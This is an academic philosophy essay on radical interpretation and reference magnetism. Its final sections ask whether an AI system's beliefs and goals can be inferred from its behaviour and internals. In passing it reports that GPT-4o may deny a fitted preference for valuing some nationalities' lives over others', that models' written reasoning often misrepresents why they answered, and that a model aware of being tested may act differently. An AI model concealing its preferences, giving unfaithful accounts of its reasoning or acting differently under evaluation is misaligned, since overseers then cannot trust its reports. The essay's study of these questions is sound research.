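Chalmers thinks that perceptual content can do more than this. Suppose Mary can perceive things up to 100 metres away, and her experience represents some of them as one metre apart. If her concept of that distance inherits its content from experience, she can combine such distances and think that there is something 200 metres away. Chalmers concludes that little of the bubble puzzle then remains, and that the theory needs no principle about induction. Perceptual content could answer the grue puzzle just as directly. When Ann looks at an emerald, she seems to be aware of its colour, and nothing in her experience concerns when someone first observes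 it.

This answer works only if thoughts have parts. Lewis's interpreter assigns Mary probabilities over whole worlds, and her having a concept of distance doesn't settle which probabilities to assign. Chalmers can say that she believes there is something 200 metres away because she accepts a mental sentence to that effect, but Lewis wanted to remain neutral on whether such sentences exist.

Williams also objects that some relation coincides with being one metre apart everywhere in Mary's surroundings but behaves bizarrely further away. If her perceptual state has the function of responding to the ordinary distance, it probably also has the function of responding to the bizarre relation, because the two never differ where she or any of her ancestors lived. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who explains perception by its biological function. It is less serious for someone who thinks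 that experience makes Mary directly aware of distance, though we can still ask what makes her aware of distance and not of the bizarre relation. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, allows that this awareness may be basic, or that it may depend on a kind of consciousness that has no physical explanation. That would give up much of what interpretationists hoped to achieve.

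Other philosophers deny that experience has content of its own. If random particles happened to form an exact copy of Sally in a world with no other life, and it seemed to the copy that there was a round, reddish thing in front of her, Pautz would say that she had a reason to believe that there was. Williams admits that it takes effort not to attribute content to her experience. But it also takes effort not to think that something red is *supposed* to cause the experience, and that thought would be mistaken, because nothing has given her states any function.

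In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, Papineau discusses a brain in a vat whose thoughts refer to parts of the computer that stimulates it. When the brain thinks it isn't in a vat, it is right, because the computer hasn't put it in the kind of "vat" its thoughts refer to. Angela Mendelovici argues that the brain is still clearly mistaken about something, so its experience must represent the world in a more basic way. Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is mistaken but doubts her explanation.

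A post on the Brains blog, *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, rejects experience-first theories on the grounds that much of what we think is unconscious. This is a good objection to the claim that only conscious states are about anything, but it has less force against Pautz or Chalmers, since both let other states get their content indirectly.

### Is Europe a rectangle?

Chalmers also argues against the kind of reference magnetism on which the world's structure settles what people mean more or less regardless of what they think. "Gold" refers to a chemical element and not to the mixed class that also includes fool's gold, and it seems to matter that the element is more natural. But speakers who learned the chemical facts also judged that fool's gold isn't gold. Chalmers therefore suggests that naturalness matters here because it is part of the speakers' own conception of gold,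 much as Schwarz suggested for "fish". It matters less for "weight" and hardly at all for "Canberra", because people don't expect those words to stand for anything especially natural.

Magnetists who want a stronger role for naturalness face a dilemma. Suppose naturalness can override the judgements that speakers would make if they knew all the relevant facts and reflected carefully. Then "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, since the area we take it to refer to has such a convoluted border. Most of us would then be badly wrong about where Europe ends. But if naturalness can't override such judgements, it seems to add nothing to them.

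A magnetist can reply that naturalness only breaks ties. Judgements are themselves open to interpretation, so even a complete set of them doesn't rule out the permuted interpretations. Chalmers thinks this is probably the best reply, but finds it suspicious that naturalness would fit so neatly with what speakers judge anyway. Naturalness would need to settle the meaning of only one word, "natural", and speakers' descriptions could settle the meanings of the others.

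The suspicion seems fair for words like "gold", but, as Chalmers recognises, some constraint beyond speakers' judgements is still needed. He suggests direct awareness for concepts of colour and space, and patterns of inference for concepts like "and" and "seven". Patterns of inference raise Kripke's puzzle again, because someone adding badly and someone quadding well might give exactly the same answers. Chalmers would distinguish them either by what they *ought* to infer or by the greater naturalness of addition, so naturalness may play a small role even in this theory.

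### Causes and functions

On a simple causal theory, a mental state represents whatever typically causes it. Soup causes a certain state in Mary, so the state represents soup. But stew may also cause it in bad light, and the theory seems to imply that the state represents soup or stew, and that Mary has made no mistake. Teleological theories, such as the one Williams adopts from Karen Neander for perception, avoid this result by appealing to functions. Mary's state may have the function of responding to soup even when stew sets it off.

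Theories of this kind explain why Mary's thoughts are about soup rather than kangaroos, which played no part in producing them. They don't explain as easily what she expects soup to do when it isn't affecting her.

Stalnaker recommends a causal constraint on a person's beliefs as a whole. Lewis's preference for natural properties is easy to apply to the predicates of a language, but Stalnaker doubts that it helps with a belief state, which is a set of possible worlds. Allowing only the sets that some theory in fairly natural terms picks out is a weak restriction, because an interpreter can still make almost any beliefs fit the person's behavior by adjusting the desires. For example, the belief that waiters bring mud to people who order soup involves nothing very unnatural. Stalnaker would therefore say that what people's beliefs are about depends partly on causal links between those beliefs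 and their surroundings. The content of a belief would then depend partly on things outside the believer, which Lewis wanted to avoid.

Grue is a problem for causal theories too. Every green thing that has caused Ann to think "green" was also grue, since someone had observed it before *t*. The obvious reply is that a thing's being green caused her thought and its being grue did not. Lewis gave three reasons for thinking that this sort of reply already relies on natural properties.

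Causes produce their effects in accordance with laws, and Lewis's account of laws relies on perfectly natural properties. Causation also depends on what would have happened without the cause. To find that out, we consider possible worlds that match ours until about the time of the cause and then diverge. The matching parts must be duplicates, and Lewis also defined duplication in terms of perfectly natural properties.

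The remaining reason concerns what can be a cause. Butter melts in a hot pan because the molecules in the pan are moving rapidly. Heat is whatever plays a certain role, and in our world molecular motion plays it. We can define a second event that occurs in a region whenever the region contains *whatever plays the role of heat*. In the actual pan, this event occurs exactly when the molecules move. But in a world where heat is a fluid, it would occur where the fluid was, so the two events aren't identical. If both were genuine, the butter would have two causes of melting where we thought there was one, and anyone could add more causes by inventing more descriptions. Lewis denied that the second event is genuine, because the property it involves is too disjunctive and whether a region has it depends on what happens elsewhere.

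Being grue has the same defects, because it is disjunctive and depends on when someone observes the thing. So a causal theorist can exclude grue by Lewis's standard, but then she has to use the distinction she hoped to avoid. Lewis doubted that the constraint on interpretation was causal, and said that if it was, his case for natural properties was already made.

Lewis's conclusion depends on his own theories of laws and causation. A philosopher who takes causation as basic could say, without further explanation, that greenness causes things and grueness doesn't. Even a philosopher who accepts Lewis's argument needs natural properties only to explain causation, and doesn't have to add a presumption that people think about natural properties.

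Even after we exclude the spurious causes, there may still be too many. The animal that someone points to when introducing the word "tiger" is also a mammal and a predator. Philosophers call this the qua-problem ("qua" is Latin for "as"), because we have to say whether the animal gives the word its meaning as a tiger, as a mammal, or as a predator. Suikkanen (2017) argues in *Non-Naturalism and Reference* that purely causal accounts of moral words fail because of this problem, and that their defenders' most promising way to avoid it relies on reference magnetism.

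Pautz gives an example where appealing to naturalness wouldn't obviously help. On an imaginary planet, every object has a black or white surface and a smaller object sealed inside it. Black objects always contain red ones and white objects always contain green ones, and a fast chemical process links the inner and outer colours. When Karl, who evolved there, looks at a black object, his brain state could have the function of responding to the black outside or to the red inside. The physical facts don't seem to settle which, and neither colour is clearly more natural.

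On the theory Pautz is criticising, the answer to this question determines how things look to Karl, and Pautz considers it incoherent for there to be no fact about whether they look black or red. We might accept that the question has no answer if it were only about a word. A defender of the theory could pick out some complicated causal relation that Karl has only to the black surface, but a slightly different relation would connect him to the red one. Pautz finds it incredible that being conscious of a colour could differ so little from not being conscious of it.

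### How much indeterminacy can we accept?

Instead of looking for another constraint, someone could accept that content is less determinate than we thought. Sometimes this is clearly the right response. Williams describes Suzy, who blames people whenever she judges that they did something "W". She also treats the fact that an action failed to produce the most pleasure as enough to prove that it was W. If "W" means wrong, her proof is bad, but if it means failing to produce the most pleasure, her blame is unreasonable. Williams sees no principled reason to prefer either interpretation, and thinks a good theory should leave the matter open.

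Interpretations that differ only by a swap rank a person's actions in the same order whatever evidence she gets, which means that both give the same predictions about what she will do. So indeterminacy between them never stops us from using beliefs and desires to predict actions, and a failure of prediction can't be what makes it intolerable.

Indeterminate content causes more trouble for explanation than for prediction. Suppose Ruth makes a will leaving her house to her granddaughter. Ruth's evidence and behaviour are the same in a world where the granddaughter gets the house and a world where the lawyer burns the will after the funeral. If an interpreter may swap these worlds, there is no fact about whether Ruth wants her granddaughter to have the house or wants the will to be burned. We can still predict that she will keep her appointment with the lawyer. But we can't truly say that she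 will keep it *because* she wants her granddaughter to have the house, since this is false on one of the correct interpretations. Nor can we say that the granddaughter got the house because Ruth wanted her to and knew how to arrange it.

The correct interpretations would agree only about what Ruth wants and expects within her own experience, and explanations in those terms come close to just describing how she is disposed to act. By contrast, it does little harm if there is no fact about whether she is 71% or 72% confident that the lawyer is honest. The indeterminacy that the permutation argument introduces is also fairly harmless here, since it doesn't affect the truth conditions of whole sentences.

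Lewis called it "a Moorean fact" that our language has a fairly determinate interpretation, and he didn't argue for it. The term comes from G. E. Moore, who held that we can be more certain of some common-sense truths than of any philosophical argument against them. Jody Azzouni denies that this certainty supports reference magnetism, and argues that three versions of the view all fail.

In one version, the world's structure makes up for what speakers can't do by themselves. Azzouni compares this to the case of ultraviolet light, which the ancient Greeks couldn't refer to because they had no way to detect it. Its existence didn't help them. Lewis could agree, because no Greek word had a use that fitted ultraviolet light. He and Azzouni disagree about whether a distinction that speakers can't detect may break a tie between candidate referents that fit equally well, and the example doesn't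 settle that.

Williams proposes another version, on which natural referents make for a simpler semantic theory. Azzouni objects that nobody has found a satisfactory measure of formal simplicity, and that such measures have little to do with what scientists mean when they call one theory simpler than another.

The version that Azzouni thinks Lewis held starts from the Moorean fact and adds that theories which presuppose determinate reference are the only serious ones available. Azzouni rejects both parts. How people use words is more intricate than Lewis realised, and mostly invisible to them, so it is unlikely to be a matter of common-sense certainty. Chomsky pointed out that we can complain in a single sentence that London is ugly and polluted and ought to be rebuilt a hundred miles away, yet no one thing seems to be both polluted now and capable of being rebuilt elsewhere. Chomsky and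 the philosopher Paul Pietroski do semantics without giving reference a central role, so Lewis's sort of theory isn't the only one available.

These objections somewhat weaken the claim that each word has a determinate referent. Azzouni goes further and holds that sentences can be true without any correspondence between words and things. But neither point makes it easier to accept that there is no fact about what Ruth wants. The two interpretations of Ruth differ about who she hopes will end up with the house, and they would still differ if no word referred to anything.

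## Can an AI system's beliefs and goals be read off its behaviour?

Nobody could carry out Lewis's project of interpreting Karl in practice, because nobody could know everything about his brain or what he would do in every circumstance. AI systems come closer to allowing this. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to give helpful answers. Its developers can inspect every number in the network, and can run it again from the same starting point with a different input. Chalmers (2025) concludes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that radical interpretation is more of a real-life task for such systems than it was for Karl.

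### Roles, evidence and kinds

Lewis's account requires inner states. In a language model, the candidates are the weights, numbers that stay fixed after training, and the activations, which change as the model processes a text. Chalmers puts standing beliefs in the weights and passing judgements in the activations. For example, a sleeping person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France but isn't making that judgement.

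We can usually only guess what Karl would do after evidence he never receives, but we can give copies of a model different evidence and see what each one does. Suppose a travel assistant recommends the cheaper of two flights. We can run it again with a prompt (the text it receives) that offers a commission on the other flight, and see whether the recommendation changes.

It's less clear which parts of a prompt count as evidence. If the prompt instructs the model to care about the environment above all, an interpreter could say that the model has acquired a new basic desire, or that it always wanted to do what people ask and has just learned what they are asking for. If both interpretations predict the same response to every prompt, running more copies won't decide between them.

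Lewis assigned attitudes by a scheme that fits a whole kind, and a language model, like his Martian, isn't a member of humankind. His example of a pocket calculator suggests that the kind should be all copies of the same model. But the same weights can produce a cautious lawyer in one conversation and a reckless pirate in the next. If the attitudes belong to the model, its desires have to make sense of both performances, perhaps as attempts to play a part. They could instead belong to the character, in which case the pirate may want gold, but it's hard to say what else belongs to the pirate's kind. The choice of kind seems to leave attitudes indeterminate here.

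### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

Computer scientists arrived at a version of Karl's problem independently. In reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. The system then learns a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, so as to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from an agent's policy. Researchers usually assume that the agent is good at collecting reward, apart from some random error.

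Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They wanted to know how an AI could learn what humans want, but their argument applies to any agent. They describe an agent by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and the planner *p* turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

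Suppose a coding agent always tests its programs before submitting them. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Interpretation | Reward for testing | Reward for not testing | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to test and is competent | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| It wants not to test and always does the opposite of what it wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
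| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Tests, whatever the rewards are |

The second pair reverses the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define the planner −*p* as the one that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative, so

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*).

A maximiser of *R* and a minimiser of −*R* therefore act alike in every situation. The third row shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the rewards. More observation wouldn't help, since the argument already assumes we know the whole policy.

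Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't pick out the right one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. The pair that gives the agent no goals does even better, because it is about as simple as any pair can be. Any program for a pair (*p*, *R*) becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply *p* to *R*, so the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest pair. Another short instruction turns the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, which gives us the pair with no goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair will be more complex, which is plausible because it also has to distinguish the agent's mistakes from its aims.

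These results depend on the programming language. In a sufficiently contrived language, the right pair has the shortest program, and there is no agreed account of which languages are reasonable. Measuring eligibility in English raised the same difficulty. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats the problem as unsolved for methods that use only behaviour, and says they can go badly wrong if they are even slightly mistaken about the planner.

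Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about planners or rewards, which we cannot get from any observation. Lewis would agree, since his principles of rationalisation and charity are assumptions of this sort. Rationalisation rules out the agent that always does the opposite of what it wants. Chalmers similarly thinks that desiring something partly consists in tending to do what one believes will bring it about.

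Requiring an interpretation to rationalise an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out the interpretation on which the agent wants nothing. If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, no alternative is ever better than what it does, so the interpretation passes Lewis's formal test of fit whatever the agent does. We can dismiss this interpretation of Karl because people normally want things. We can't assume the same of a coding agent, because what it would normally want is part of what we are trying to find out. We could reply that an interpretation should also predict behaviour, and that indifference gives no reason to expect the agent to run tests rather than skip them. This seems right, but it adds a requirement to Lewis's formal test.

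### What more observation can settle

A good deal remains open even if we know how the agent plans. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for agents that are rational apart from a known kind of randomness. Let *h* be any function that gives each situation a number. We can replace the reward *r* for taking action *a* in situation *s* with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *h*(*s*) − β E[*h*(*s*′)],

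where *s*′ is the next situation, E is its expected value and β is how much the agent discounts the future. The agent's behaviour stays the same, so no amount of data from that environment can distinguish *r*′ from *r*.

Suppose a delivery robot goes through a door into a corridor and from there to a laboratory, and doesn't discount the future. If *h* is 5 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere, the robot's reward is now 5 lower for going through the door and 5 higher for leaving the corridor. On one interpretation the robot doesn't mind corridors, and on the other it hates entering them and loves leaving them. The ranking of routes to the laboratory is the same on both, because the two changes in reward cancel out.

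*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of situations and actions, and adds that behaviour also leaves open the rewards for anything that has no chance of happening. But changing the environment can help distinguish between possible rewards. If builders moved the door so that it opened straight into the laboratory, the second robot would still lose 5 by using it but never get the 5 back, so it might take the lift instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a reward function learned in environments that work differently enough will carry over to new ones, even if it isn't exactly the right one.

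Some researchers measure the remaining ambiguity rather than trying to remove it. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a range of reward functions for a language model and uses their spread to measure how much the behaviour leaves undetermined. This is more honest than reporting a single answer, but the calculation assumes that higher rewards make a response more likely, so the spread doesn't include Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs.

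Beliefs are open in a similar way. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its patients. We want to use it for people who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Their example contains two models of how the disease works, both of which fit everything the AI has learned and done. These are the proportions of patients who do well:

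| | Its present patients, on both models | With the drug, on the first model | With the drug, on the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treatment A** | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Treatment B** | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The AI now prefers treatment B. It will still prefer B for the new patients if it believes the first model, but will switch to A if it believes the second. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when past behaviour lets us rule out a decision in a new setting. Roughly, ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common among the old cases. They also prove that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

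Unlike the swapped worlds in which Mary's soup becomes a kangaroo, the two medical models lead to different behaviour if the AI meets a patient on the drug, so Lewis's principle of fit can decide between them. We could apply it by describing such a patient to a copy of the AI. (If the AI can tell that it's only a test, though, its evidence isn't the same as it would be in a hospital.)

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

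A more direct method is to ask language models what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, none newer than 2024, and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

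They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around a mean μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

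Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, less than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options produced a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. The utility of a gamble was close to the average utility of its outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time.

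The most widely reported finding is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by fitting a curve, *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* were 1 for both countries and *b* were 2.3 higher for Japan, saving ten American lives would have the same utility as saving one Japanese life, because ln(10) is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having this preference if asked directly.

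As with a representation theorem, a good fit shows only that the model chooses as if it had these utilities. An interpretationist may consider that enough, provided the utilities also explain the rest of what the model does. But other researchers have found that the choices depend on how the questions are asked.

When the models had no clear preference, they often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. They point out that the utilities predict other choices better if they average over both orders, so that such answers count as 50–50. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) instead holds that a model whose choice changes with the order is responding to surface form and has no preference to express.

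The better predictions don't decide between these views, because averaging would also help if the habit were mere noise. Making one option slightly better might decide between them. Someone who is indifferent between two holidays will take the one that comes with a free dinner, wherever it is on the page. If a small improvement doesn't change the model's answer, indifference is a poor explanation.

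In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, but also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral. The researchers suggest that forced choices often make models look more decisive than they are. This matters for *Utility Engineering*, which treats the decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences are becoming complete.

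Numerical answers can be inconsistent too. If a customer would pay £30 for one lamp and £20 for another, she should be willing to pay £10 to exchange the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to make judgements of this kind on a person's behalf, and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises those judgements. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses several rankings instead of one.

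There is also evidence of stability. Mazeika and colleagues got very similar utilities from GPT-4o across seven languages, with different labels for the options, and when they asked in the middle of a programming task. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording moderately affects how models describe their own values but hardly affects the decisions that a value is supposed to guide. So the choices should not be dismissed as random, but it is less clear that what stays stable is a desire.

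### Do the fitted preferences guide action?

For Lewis, a state is a desire partly because of what it leads its owner to do. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether utilities fitted to a model's choices have such effects. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

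Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the prompt included a plea for effort, judges preferred the work 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. The models also took the sponsor into account. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

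An interpreter who wants to keep the fitted desires could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or didn't think that trying harder would help them win. The results for harmful outcomes make the first explanation less convincing. She could also say that the models always try equally hard for any decent cause. But then the desires would explain little beyond the answers she used to identify them.

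In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three models 15 tests of preference from economics and psychology, then had them play three games in which helping others or the environment could cost them money. In the tests, the models gave a partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight for its own sake.

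To estimate preferences from the games, Abels and colleagues had to deal with the planner problem. Suppose each token a model contributes returns 0.6 to it and 0.8 to its partner, and the partner always copies the model's last move. A model that contributes a token may care about its partner, or it may care only about itself and look one round ahead, since it loses 0.4 now and gains 0.8 when the partner copies it. They therefore estimated the models' preferences together with their foresight, consistency and tendency to repeat themselves, and noted that more of one and less of another can explain the same choices.

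Abels and colleagues' method includes normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann called for. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β*q*), where *q* is the action's value to the model and β here measures how reliably the model picks the better action. In a game with one round, reversing the signs of both β and *q* leaves the probabilities unchanged. Abels and colleagues require β to be at least zero, which excludes an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants. They also start by expecting models to plan well, and give this up only if the models' choices count against it.

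With these assumptions, preferences estimated from one game helped to predict choices in the others. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions much better than the preferences the models state. But even when a prompt described someone who cared only about the environment, the estimated weight on the environment was 0.88 in one game, 0.99 in another and 0.42 in the third. Perhaps the goal changed between games, or perhaps the model was confused in the third game and its choices only seemed to reflect a different goal.

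### Looking inside

Chalmers proposes to use what happens inside the system as well. An interpreter of an AI could start from facts about its surroundings and computational facts, which include the network's structure, weights, activations and history, rather than from all the physical facts that Lewis allowed. Chalmers's aim is a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

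The log has to record attitudes as well as contents. An AI system that believes banks often refuse loans to members of some group is very different from one that has this as a goal. The log also has to record whole propositions, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to kill them.

In January 2025, Chalmers surveyed the available methods for identifying an AI system's beliefs and goals and found that each could do part of this task. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the activations for "the Eiffel Tower" until a model no longer completes the sentence with "Paris". They then restore the activations piece by piece to find which ones bring the answer back. If they alter the network at that point, the model can be made to say that the tower is in Rome and even to recommend flights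 to Rome for people who want to see it. But when they ask the altered model to name a tower in Rome, it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower, so it's doubtful that they have changed a belief.

Another method uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict whether a given proposition is true from a network's activations. Probes of a network trained on the board game Othello can detect whether there is a black piece on a particular square. If researchers change the activations to the pattern for a white piece, the network makes moves that suit a white piece. This is good evidence by Lewis's standards, because the network's internal state has both the right causes and the right effects. But researchers need a separate probe for each proposition, and they must already know which propositions are true.

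Sparse auto-encoders break a network's activations down into millions of features, without needing a list of propositions in advance. Many of these features seem to stand for concepts rather than whole propositions. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Some models also write out their reasoning in whole sentences, but Chalmers warns that this reasoning often misrepresents why a model gave its answer, and probably leaves a lot out.

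None of these methods clearly recovers goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that predict a model's fitted utilities from its activations, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activations contain information about what the model will choose. To show that the activations play the role of a desire, researchers would have to change them and see whether the model's actions change to match.

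If an agent compares outcomes before acting, rather than following a stored list of responses, evidence about its internal workings could rule out the interpretation on which it wants nothing. Such evidence is less useful for ruling out the reversed pair, on which the agent chooses what it wants least. Suppose some component is more active for the outcomes a model then chooses. We could say that it represents how good they are, or that it represents how bad they are and a later component selects the worst. The wiring is the same either way, so to decide between these interpretations we still need the principle that desires tend to lead to their own satisfaction.

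### Do language models believe anything?

If to have beliefs and desires is just to be well interpreted as having them, current AI systems may already have some. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language-model agent whose goal is to hold a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. Without that goal, little would connect the agent's many conversations during the day or explain why a party gradually takes shape.

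In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of all the main theories of representation, including causal and teleological ones. They ask separately whether the models' dispositions to act are organised enough for beliefs and desires. A system could contain states with suitable content and still behave too haphazardly to have either. The results on forced choices and incentives bear directly on this second question, but are mixed so far.

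Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that a language model is like a library, in that its words have meaning only because people wrote the texts it learned from. But a model can invent a new name for something and go on to use it. If using a new name to refer requires an intention, this is some evidence that the model has intentions. Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationism can make sense of this.

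By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, which language models can't plausibly have. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a position between these views, on which a model's outputs can be true or false because of its designers' intentions.

Lewis's theory gives some support to the view that a chatbot's outputs have meaning. If conventions among people give "it's raining" its truth condition, the sentence seems to keep that condition when a chatbot produces it, whether or not the chatbot intends anything. A critic could deny that the chatbot is using English. But even if its outputs have meaning, we can't infer anything from that about what the chatbot believes. Someone can read a true sentence off a thermometer, for example, without supposing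 that the thermometer believes it.

Chalmers thinks researchers can avoid much of this dispute. A thermostat represents the temperature and has the goal of changing it in a sense that doesn't require a mind. A thought log could record attitudes in the same sense. This approach is sensible for predicting what a system will do, but it doesn't avoid the problem of indeterminacy, since we still have to say which goal the system has.

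### Contents that aren't natural to us

The methods for looking inside a network mostly search for contents that people can already put into words. Researchers decide which propositions to probe for. Researchers who applied sparse auto-encoders to Claude 3 Sonnet had Claude label the features, and just under half turned out to be interpretable. The rest may carry information we have no words for, or may be by-products of the method. Chalmers expects that a thought log might need new notation for propositions that no human sentence expresses.

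We might presume that an AI's beliefs and goals involve natural properties, in either of two senses. Lewis's presumption favours properties that are natural regardless of anyone's interests, so it would apply to a language model or a Martian as much as to Karl. Presuming that the properties are natural *to us* is more like measuring eligibility by how simply a property can be defined in English, and it risks treating an unfamiliar distinction as a clumsy version of one of ours.

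We have some reason to make the second presumption about language models anyway. They learn from human writing, and people then reward the answers they like, so a model that drew very different distinctions from ours would often predict the wrong word. This reason is much weaker for a system that learns only from, for example, share prices. Even for a language model, it applies only to the cases that occur in training. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also responds to some other bridges, so "the Golden Gate Bridge" may be our nearest phrase for what it represents rather than an exact translation.

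This reason is also empirical, whereas Lewis denied that his presumption was a discovery about how people happen to think. If we suspect that a medical AI has learned "healthy, or from the hospital that supplied the training data" instead of "healthy", we can test it on patients from elsewhere. Presuming before the test that it has the ordinary concept could be dangerous, because an AI with the unusual concept might give the wrong treatment.

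No such test would decide between interpretations that differ only by swapped worlds. The choice between them still matters to someone who thinks an AI's life goes well when it gets what it wants. The agent in the simulated town might want its guests to enjoy the party, or might want them only to seem to enjoy it whenever the agent is there to notice. If the guests are secretly bored, the agent's desire is satisfied on the second interpretation but not on the first.
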